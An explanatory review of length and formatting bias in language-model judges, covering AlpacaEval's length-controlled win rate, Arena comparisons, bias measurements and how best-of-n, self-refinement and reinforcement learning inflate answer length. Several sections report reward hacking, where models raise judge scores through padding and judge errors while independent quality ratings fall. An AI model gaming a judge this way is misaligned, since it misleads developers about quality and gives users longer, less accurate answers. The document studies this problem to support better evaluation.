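# Verbosity bias in language-model judges and length-controlled scoring under optimization

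## Language-model judges, win rates and search against a score

A language-model judge reads an answer, or two answers to the same question, and returns a score or a preference. Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer of two answers when the extra words add no quality. A related formatting bias is the tendency to prefer headings, lists and bold type for their own sake. These biases matter because developers now leave much of their grading to judges, and use the verdicts to rank chatbots, pick among drafts and train new models. A judge that gives credit for length can reward padding in all of these uses. Researchers have built statistical corrections that try to remove the effect of length from the score. It is harder to tell whether the corrections still work when someone optimizes against the corrected score, because that depends on how judges work and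 what developers do with their scores.

### How a judge scores text

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name and described its basic forms. In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A judge can also grade a single answer with a number. A typical grading prompt, such as the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Single grading takes fewer judgments, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but it can miss small differences. Zheng and colleagues also expected single grades to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. Either kind of prompt can include a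 reference answer, which in mathematics reduced the number of trials in which GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20.

A judge can also work through a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that it checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate the score. Desirable properties carry positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. An answer earns the absolute value of a criterion's weight by having a desirable property or lacking an undesirable one, and its score is the sum earned divided by the sum available. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming a drug interaction, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor, and minus 2 for inventing a dose. An answer that names the interaction but neither advises a visit nor invents a dose earns 5 + 2 out of 10, or 0.7. Xu, Hirasawa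 and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, attribute the growing interest in rubrics to their use in training, in fields where answers are hard to check by other means. They also found that judges favour score options at particular positions in the rubric's list, so making the criteria explicit does not by itself remove bias.

### Why judges took over from human raters

Open-ended questions have no answer key, and older automatic metrics, which measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference text, work badly on them. The alternative was human raters, who are slow and expensive. In 2023, AlpacaEval's maintainers estimated that a thousand human comparisons for their automatic benchmark of chat models cost $300 and took about ten hours. Their GPT-4 judge did the same work for $13.60 in 24 minutes.

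GPT-4 predicted human preferences about as well as a person did. Zheng and colleagues found that it agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. Both figures were lower on AlpacaEval's data, where a single GPT-4 verdict matched the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time and a single human rater matched the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. GPT-4 did better because it was more consistent. People often disagreed with one another, while GPT-4 mostly gave the same verdict each time, even when it was wrong. This hardly matters for ranking a few models, but it matters a lot for optimization, because scattered errors tend to cancel over many comparisons, while a search can find and exploit a repeated error.

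Language-model judges are now routine in research as well. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined papers on long-form text generation and found that half of the hand-annotated papers used such judges. It also found that the share of long-form generation papers with any human evaluation was falling.

### AlpacaEval and the win rate

AlpacaEval's second version has become a standard setting for work on length bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The benchmark has 805 fixed instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For each instruction, the evaluated model writes one answer and a fixed baseline model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023, supplies another. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two.

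The judge replies with a single token (the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model produces at each step). The software does not simply record which answer that token names. It reads the probabilities that the judge model assigned to the possible replies and turns them into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer. The raw win rate is the average of these numbers, times 100:

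win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

In a miniature version with three instructions (a recipe, a cover letter and an explanation of the tides), the judge's probabilities of preferring the evaluated model's answer are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. They average 0.60, so the win rate is 60%. Counting wins instead would give two out of three, or 67%, and would treat the narrow win on the cover letter the same as the clear win on the recipe. The baseline's win rate is 40%, and any model compared with its own answers scores 50%.

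If someone now pads the explanation of the tides by restating its main points, and the judge's probability goes from 0.30 to 0.60, the win rate rises to 70% even though readers learn nothing more about tides. The formula does not distinguish between the two cases. AlpacaEval guards against position bias, a judge's habit of favouring whichever answer comes first or second, by randomly shuffling the order. Length can't be shuffled in this way because it is part of the answer. The benchmark instead tries to correct for it with a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would have been if the answers were equally long.

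According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the AlpacaEval leaderboard last changed on December 27, 2024, and includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. A newer option uses a different judge, but its results are not comparable with the published ones. AlpacaEval's maintainers have always advised against using it for serious decisions such as whether to release a model.

### Chatbot Arena as the yardstick

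Showing that a judge is biased requires something to compare it with, usually Chatbot Arena, a public website now named Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site in detail. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena has collected more than 82 million votes.

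The site ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This gives each language model a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A language model rated a beats one rated b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), so equal ratings give each a 50% chance of winning, and a one-unit lead gives the higher-rated one about a 73% chance.

Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons because a large crowd could hardly share one grading scale, and later evidence supports them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024, and found that absolute standards drifted while preferences between two answers stayed stable. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a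 month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

Researchers usually compare a benchmark with Arena using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. AlpacaEval's raw win rate had a correlation of 0.94 with Arena across 38 models.

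Dubois and colleagues treat Arena as a "silver standard", which seems about right. They note that internet users may respond more to surface features than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy, so a benchmark could match Arena closely and share its weaknesses. Selection can also affect the leaderboard scores. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies test unreleased variants under codenames, and a variant's score joins the public leaderboard only if the company releases it. A company that tries several variants and releases the one voters like best has optimized slightly for human votes.

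### Four ways to search against a score

Search, in this setting, is any process that generates candidates and keeps those that score well.

Best-of-n is the simplest kind of search against a score. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them all, and the user gets only the top one. The AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, which Dubois and colleagues reproduce in part, listed a system named Samba-CoE-v0.2 with and without best-of-16. With best-of-16, its raw win rate was 27.0% rather than 21.8%, and its answers were 7% longer on average. Some of that gain may well be real quality, but we can't tell how much from the raw win rate.

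In self-refinement, a model drafts an answer, receives a judge's score or critique, and revises, often for several rounds. The judge may be another copy of the same model. Reward hacking can occur even though no weights change. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) found that in an essay-writing task, the judge's scores rose over the rounds while human annotators' scores fell.

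Prompt optimization changes a model's instructions but not the model itself. A program tests many wordings of a prompt on a set of example questions, has a judge score the answers, and creates the next round of wordings from the best ones. A language model often proposes the edits. If the judge rewards detail, a wording that asks for more detail has a good chance of being kept.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which is called the policy. The policy writes answers, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often replace the judge with a reward model, trained on preference data to output a numerical score. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on grades that OpenAI's o3-mini gave without a rubric. The trained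 model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0% to 42.2%, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 28.2% to 26.9%.

### When the score and the quality part

The developer wants intended quality, meaning answers that are correct, useful and no longer than they need to be, but can compute only a proxy for it, the judge's score. A proxy that tracks quality well on ordinary text can stop tracking it once someone selects text for a high score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people put pressure on it for control.

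A score can correlate well with quality across models and still favor long answers when it is used to choose among one model's drafts. Suppose the score is an answer's quality plus a small bonus for length. Across dozens of very different models, quality varies so much that the bonus seldom changes the order. But a hundred drafts from one model may be nearly equal in quality, and the top scorer is then likely to be one of the long ones. AlpacaEval's history fits this explanation. Its designers first left length uncontrolled because human raters had shown similar biases. According to Dubois and colleagues, its use as a public leaderboard then revealed that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases far more than they likely could have exploited human ones.

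Mahmoud and colleagues measured how a training judge diverges from stronger judges as a policy is optimized against it. They trained a Qwen model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to grade answers against rubrics, and held out a panel of three much stronger models for evaluation. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of rubric criteria. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the policy to have newly satisfied during training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% (by rubric weight) early in the run and 65% by the end, so the policy's apparent gains came increasingly from the judge's mistakes.

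With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checking the rubrics, the share of false credits did not rise, staying between 15% and 21%. But when the panel compared the resulting model with the original, its preference depended on whether it used the rubric. Following the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when judging overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The judge had applied the rubric fairly well, but the rubric left out things that matter. Conciseness fell most, by 2.91 points on a seven-point scale. The panel also consists of language models, so it could miss the same problems as the judges it checks. However, a general preference for length would have led it to favour the trained model, whose answers had grown much longer, and it preferred the original when judging without the rubric.

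### Three lengths

"Length" can refer to three different texts in this work, and a measure that restrains one may leave the others free to grow.

A model's prompt consists of the user's question and any standing instructions from the developer. In AlpacaEval, both models answer the same instruction, so the instruction's length cannot directly favour either one. When an optimizer lengthens the developer's instructions, the judge's input normally doesn't include the added text, so the score changes only if the answers change. A longer prompt does require more processing on every call.

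Many recent models write hidden reasoning before they answer. This reasoning takes time and money and can improve the answer, but developers usually remove it before grading, so the judge cannot reward its length.

Length bias in the strict sense concerns only the length of the answer, which is the text the judge reads. AlpacaEval's correction adjusts for this same length. If a model thinks for ten thousand tokens and replies in fifty, or follows a two-page prompt that demands one-line replies, the judge still sees a short answer.

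## How much judges favour long and formatted answers

Length bias is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. Suppose two models explain how to get a wine stain out of a shirt. One gives a method in two sentences, and the other gives the same method and adds that it ruins silk. A judge would be right to prefer the second answer. But if the second answer only made the same point in three times as many words, preferring it would be length bias.

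To tell the two cases apart, researchers try to vary an answer's length while holding its quality fixed. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two imperfect ways to do this. Researchers can lengthen an answer without adding information, but the rewrite may also change its style or fluency. Or they can sample several answers and check whether the judge tends to pick the longer ones, but the samples may differ in quality. A benchmark that measures something other than length bias can keep lengths equal instead. *JudgeBench* (2024), which tests whether judges can spot the correct answer in a pair, takes both answers from the same model, so correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561.

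The rewriting method dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the list items. GPT-4 preferred the padded answers much less often than the other judges they tested. In the same year, Saito and colleagues described verbosity bias in models that label preference data for training.

### Adding filler and cutting content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) combined the rewriting test with its opposite. In the expansion test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short and a long answer to each of 50 questions. The long answers were meant to elaborate without adding facts, and they averaged 178 words, compared with 64 for the short ones. Each judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, which was the expected verdict. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks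 the shorter. A judge that picks the longer answer 30 times and the shorter 10 times, with 10 ties, scores 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40.

In the truncation test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary. The longer answer should win because the shorter one lacks content. A judge that chose answers only for their length would also pass, so truncation alone can't reveal length bias. The test does help interpret a low expansion score, which could also come from a judge that prefers short answers or fails to detect missing content.

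| Judge | Expansion bias, basic prompt | Expansion bias, S5 | Expansion bias, S8 | Truncation accuracy, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

With the basic prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models clearly favoured the longer version. Soumik interprets Claude's score of −0.12 as a preference for concise answers, but that is a margin of only six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's margin was two pairs. Neither Claude nor GPT-4o seems to have shown a clear bias under this prompt. All five judges usually noticed missing content. Even Llama, which did worst, got 22 of the 25 truncation pairs right.

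The preference for longer answers varies with the prompt. Soumik's S5 is a chain-of-thought prompt, under which the judge analyses the answers step by step before giving a verdict. S8 adds a rubric with scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth. It also runs the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. Neither prompt includes an instruction to ignore length. Under both, GPT-4o went from roughly neutral to clearly preferring the longer answer, and four of the five judges had a higher bias score under S8 than under the basic prompt. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may make the longer answer seem more thorough. The rubric's criteria of completeness and reasoning depth might contribute, but they can't fully explain the shift, because S5 has no rubric and moved GPT-4o almost as far.

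S8 was also the best strategy Soumik tested for matching human votes on ordinary questions. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preference labels, it raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%. So a prompt can make a judge agree with people more often and also make it easier to sway with padding, which a developer who chose the prompt by agreement rate alone would miss.

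The expansion test has two weaknesses. Soumik did not ask human readers whether the longer versions were better, and an explanation with no new facts can still be easier to follow. Soumik also reports that in 16 of the 50 pairs, the model's attempted expansion was shorter than the original. The scoring goes by actual length, so in those pairs a judge that picks the original is counted as preferring the longer answer, even though the original has no added filler.

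### Desirability and information mass

Judges don't reward every kind of extra text. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to explain which kinds they do reward by splitting the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers what makes an answer acceptable whatever its length, such as being correct, consistent and free of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who knows the question. New details add both length and information mass, whereas a paragraph that repeats the previous one word for word adds only length, because it is entirely predictable.

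To test this, they varied one part while trying to hold the other steady. They altered the answers of AlpacaEval's baseline model and had AlpacaEval's judge compare them with the model's ordinary answers, which have a win rate of 50% against themselves. Repeating each answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. It also fell when they prompted the model to be biased, illogical, self-contradictory or toxic, or to fill its answers with unrelated detail. A prompt that asked for sound reasoning raised it. In a second experiment, they changed only how much the model was asked to cover. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

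Hu and colleagues then wrote a one-paragraph prompt asking for answers that were "richly detailed", relevant and logical. It raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.0% to 70.2%. Three other models gained an average of 20 to 23 percentage points across six sets of questions.

This may help explain Soumik's results. A judge may give a lower score to an answer that visibly repeats itself but a higher score to one that restates a point in new words, because the restatement looks like added content. This link is only plausible, though, because the two studies used different judges.

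The split is a limited account of bias. Hu and colleagues assume that the two parts add up, but their experiments show only that each part matters. Entropy measures how surprising a text is, not how useful it is, and an invented date can be as surprising as a real one. If a detailed answer wins because readers want the detail, the judge is right to prefer it. The 20-point gain therefore probably mixes fair preference with bias, and the experiment can't separate the two. Hu and colleagues' remedy is to compare answers of similar length.

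### The accuracy gap

A different measure avoids rewriting answers altogether. It takes pairs for which people have already chosen the better answer and splits them by whether that answer is the longer or the shorter one:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 40. A judge that agrees with them on 54 of the first group (90%) and 20 of the second (50%) has an overall accuracy of 74% and a length bias of +40 points, the difference between those two rates. Another judge that scored 74% in both groups would have the same overall accuracy and no length bias. Because people's choices define the right answer, this measure doesn't penalize a judge for preferring a long answer that people also preferred.

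Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, used this measure on judges that compare answers to questions about images. GPT-4o had a length bias of 32.9 points on one benchmark. They also split the pairs by which answer was more informative, meaning that it added more facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when people had preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they had preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 points. In one example, the question is what a park is called, and the photograph doesn't show the name. The judge picks an answer with a made-up name over one stating that the name isn't visible, although the same model replies that the name can't be determined when it is given the question directly.

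Zou and colleagues then kept only pairs whose answers were nearly equal in length. GPT-4o's informativeness gap shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so most of it was not due to length. Even after a correction for length alone, a judge could still reward confident, specific, false detail in an answer of the same length. Judges that read only text may behave differently, since they have no image to neglect.

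The accuracy gap is also an imperfect measure of length bias, because the two groups contain different questions, and pairs in which the shorter answer is right may be harder to judge. If the long answers in those pairs contain subtle errors, a judge could miss them even if it had no length bias. An expansion test avoids this problem because both versions answer the same question with roughly the same content.

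### Judges compared with people

People like long answers too, so a judge's preference for length is worrying mainly where it exceeds theirs. The best recent comparison is in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which gave twelve judges and a team of human annotators the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges favoured the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than the annotators did. The gap was 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

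The excess depended on the difference in length. When annotators and judges rated overall quality, the excess was practically zero for answers whose lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Earlier, *OffsetBias* (2024) also found that length began to mislead a judge once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies this limit when it measures biases other than length, leaving out pairs whose rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one.

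Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content vary together in their pairs, so the excess isn't a pure measure of verbosity bias. Their results also rank the judges differently from Soumik's, so a judge that passes one test could still fail the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured the longer version in the expansion test but was close to people here, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear bias in the expansion test but exceeded people by 6.6 points here. This may be because the expansion test measures the response to filler, while this one measures departures from human taste on ordinary answers, where the longer one often has more to offer. The prompts also differ, and Soumik's results show how much that can matter.

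Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, made a similar comparison for spoken answers. The share of comparisons won by the longer answer exceeded the share won by the shorter one by 12.9 percentage points for people and 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, the most biased judge. These data don't really support the paper's conclusion that judges have a much stronger length bias than people. The gap was 14.2 points for GPT-4o Realtime, barely above the figure for people, and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, well below it. Even Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose the longer answer in 58.6% of comparisons, against 56.5% for people, and the margins of error overlap.

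In some settings, people are more biased towards long answers than judges are. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, found that human annotators favoured longer answers slightly more than its judges did. In Mikhailov and colleagues' Hindi data, annotators favoured the longer answer 77.0% of the time and judges 74.2%. So the common claim that judges are more biased than people holds on average for recent models, but not for every judge or language.

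A judge can favour longer answers and still rank models much as people do. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, tested judges on spoken versions of Chatbot Arena answers. In pairs that people had rated as ties, every judge they tested favoured the longer answer. Yet GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. They explain that the bias mostly affects pairs of similar quality, that ties made up only about 20% of their data, and that the longer answers did not come consistently from the same models.

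Mikhailov and colleagues also found that length matters in near-ties. When annotators called a tie and a judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The ranking is safe only while the last of Manakul and colleagues' conditions holds. If one developer makes a model's answers longer across the board, the bias favours that model in all those near-ties.

### Headings, lists and bold type

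Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. For 50 questions, Soumik compared an answer in plain prose with the same content in Markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first answer could not explain the result. On the same scale as the expansion test, the bias towards Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

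Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is fair. To estimate how much, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, picked it 53% of the time. Two people are a very small sample, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, but the gap between them and the Gemini models is too wide for sampling error to explain easily.

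The judges' preference for Markdown depended heavily on the subject of the question. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown every time for mathematics, but in creative writing Claude had no preference and Gemini only a weak one. GPT-4o preferred prose for stories and poems. This suggests that the judges respond partly to whether formatting suits the task.

Soumik changed all the formatting at once, so the test can't separate the effect of bold type from that of lists or headings. Human votes give some idea of how these effects might differ. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. They estimated how much an answer's odds of winning rose when it used one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

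| Feature | Rise in odds, feature alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

Most of the estimates shrink sharply as more features are added to the model, because long answers also tend to have more lists and more bold type. In the last column, the estimate for lists is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for bold type shrinks least, but the effect is still modest, since 11% higher odds would raise an even chance of winning to about 52.6%. The votes came from people, and nobody assigned the formatting at random, so the figures can't show that bold type wins votes, let alone that it sways a language-model judge. They do show why a study that looks at lists alone could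 mistake an effect of length for an effect of lists.

Formatting sways judges much less when one answer is clearly wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges 500 pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. The correct solution was in plain text, and the wrong one had step headings, typeset equations and a boxed final answer. In one problem, a person has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The plain solution gives the correct total of 490 pieces of fruit, and the formatted one gives 290. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct solution 97.6% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, 91.2%. The experiment had no version in which both solutions were plain, so some of the errors may be ordinary mathematical mistakes.

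### Telling a judge to ignore length

The simplest remedy would be to warn the judge about the bias. Yin and colleagues added a passage to the judge's prompt that described verbosity bias and told the judge not to favour an answer for showing more work or using more words, and they wrote a similar warning about formatting. They also tried what they call self-debiasing, in which the judge gives a verdict, writes a critique of whether the named bias influenced it, and then judges again. Each figure below is the percentage of 500 mathematics pairs in which the judge chose the correct solution over a longer or better-formatted wrong one.

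| Judge and bias | Standard prompt | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, length | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, formatting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B, formatting | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

The warnings had almost no effect. The length warning helped Claude on six pairs out of 500 and slightly hurt the other two judges, including Gemma, which had the most room to improve. The formatting warning slightly lowered all three scores. Changes this small could be noise, but they give no reason to rely on a warning.

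Warnings do help in some cases. When the wrong answer came with invented academic citations, a warning about false authority raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8% and Claude's from 78.8% to 90.6%. Warnings may work better here because a judge can easily discount a suspect citation, whereas it still has to find the mistake in a long mathematical solution.

That would also fit the success of self-critique, which has the judge look at the problem again. It raised accuracy in all six rows of the table, including by 15 points for Gemma on length. But a second look doesn't fully explain the gains. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to check for "any systematic bias" without naming one, its accuracy on the length pairs was 94.8%, hardly better than with the standard prompt. It reached 97.8% when the prompt listed seven biases, including verbosity, without saying which applied.

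Each of these pairs has one correct answer, and the standard prompt already includes an instruction to look for it. Open-ended questions have no single correct answer, so the judge has to decide how much detail is enough. Soumik, who also tested judges on open-ended questions, found no prompting strategy that reduced length bias in every model.

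## Why answers grow when a judge's score is optimized

A judge that scores longer answers only slightly higher can still make answers much longer if a search repeatedly selects candidates by its scores. Each round of selection slightly favors longer candidates, and these small advantages can add up.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a language model writes several drafts of an answer, and a judge scores each one by the formula

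score = Q + bL

Here Q is the draft's quality, L is its length, and b is the strength of the judge's length bias. We assume that quality and length each follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We also assume that they are independent, so a long draft is as likely to be bad as a short one. If b is 0.3, making a draft one standard deviation longer raises its score as much as making it 0.3 standard deviations better.

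With best-of-n, the winner is on average longer than a typical draft by

b / √(1 + b²) × M(n)

standard deviations, where M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 drafts, M(n) is about 1.77.

The formula comes from splitting the winner's score into its two parts. The variance of the scores is 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, and the length bonus contributes 0.09 of that, or about 8%. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 1.044, so the best of 16 scores is on average 1.77 × 1.044 = 1.84 points above the mean. Length contributes about 8% of this lead, or 0.15 points. Each standard deviation of length adds 0.3 points, so the winner is about half a standard deviation longer than average, or 51 words if the standard deviation of length is 100 words.

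| Drafts (n) | M(n) | Extra words in the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 30 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 93 |

A single round of selection does little harm. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts is 1.69 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 1.77 if the judge had no length bias. The score in this example has a correlation of 0.96 with quality, so a developer who compared the two would probably be satisfied with the judge. Length also grows slowly with the number of drafts, and going from 16 to 1,000 adds only another 42 words.

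*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested the single-round case for formatting. Reward models picked the best of n answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the share of winners with bold type or lists rose as n grew. With a reward model that the researchers had deliberately biased towards both, the share with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are moderate for a reward model with a built-in bias, which fits the slow growth in the table.

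### Repeated rounds

Length grows much faster if the search runs in rounds and each round starts from the last winner. If the new drafts vary around that winner as widely as the first drafts varied around their average, each round of 16 drafts adds another 51 words, and ten rounds add about 510. Choosing once among 160 drafts would add only about 77, because all of them would vary around the original average and few would be far from it.

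Quality is likely to stop improving at some point, because an answer that is already correct and clear can't get much better, but the answer can always get longer. As the drafts become more alike in quality, the judge's choices depend more on the length bonus. If the standard deviation of quality falls to s, the extra length per round becomes b / √(s² + b²) × M(n). With 16 drafts, that is 51 words when s is 1, 125 words when s is 0.3, and 177 words when all the drafts are equally good. Answers therefore grow more than three times as fast in the last case as in the first, even though the judge's bias hasn't changed.

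The model is only an illustration. It assumes that every extra word raises the score by the same amount, but Hu and colleagues found that repeating an answer lowered its win rate. It also assumes that new drafts fully inherit the winner's length, but a language model may well drift back towards its usual length. Reinforcement learning moves only part of the way towards the winners at each step, though training may run for hundreds of steps.

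The most important assumption for interpreting the evidence is that length and quality are independent. If better drafts tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.3, even a judge with no length bias will pick winners that are 53 words longer than average. Longer answers alone are therefore not evidence of length bias. To show that answers have grown without getting better, researchers have to measure quality separately from the score being optimized.

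### Longer answers from preference training

By 2023, researchers had reported that reinforcement learning from human preferences made answers much longer without necessarily improving them. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) found similar growth with direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

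The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. In a set of dialogues from Anthropic, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet after DPO training, Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Its answers grew longer the further training let it depart from its starting point.

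DPO trains on a fixed set of answers and never selects among new ones, so repeated selection can't directly explain why its answers grow longer. Park and colleagues link the growth to extrapolation. The model seems to learn that slightly longer answers are better and to apply this to lengths not covered by the training data.

People chose the preferred answers in both datasets, so answers can get longer even without a language-model judge. A judge can then make this look like progress by scoring the longer answers higher. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 finding about models with 13 billion parameters, whose answers GPT-4 compared with those of an older OpenAI model. The models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their answers. Answers with more distinct tokens can also have more content, so the correlation doesn't prove that GPT-4 was wrong.

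### Training against a rubric

The study by Mahmoud and colleagues is the best evidence so far on what happens during training, because it measured both length and quality. They trained their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm made the answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. Each new batch came from the updated policy, much as in the repeated rounds above. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the better GPT-OSS-120B, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

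With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The panel then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

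The longer answers added some substance, since completeness rose by 1.07 points, but every other rating fell and the panel thought the answers worse overall. These ratings help explain the split verdict described earlier (85.8% for the trained model with the rubric, 78.4% for the original without it). On the 432 prompts where a majority of the panel picked a winner under both methods, the winner was the same only 27.8% of the time.

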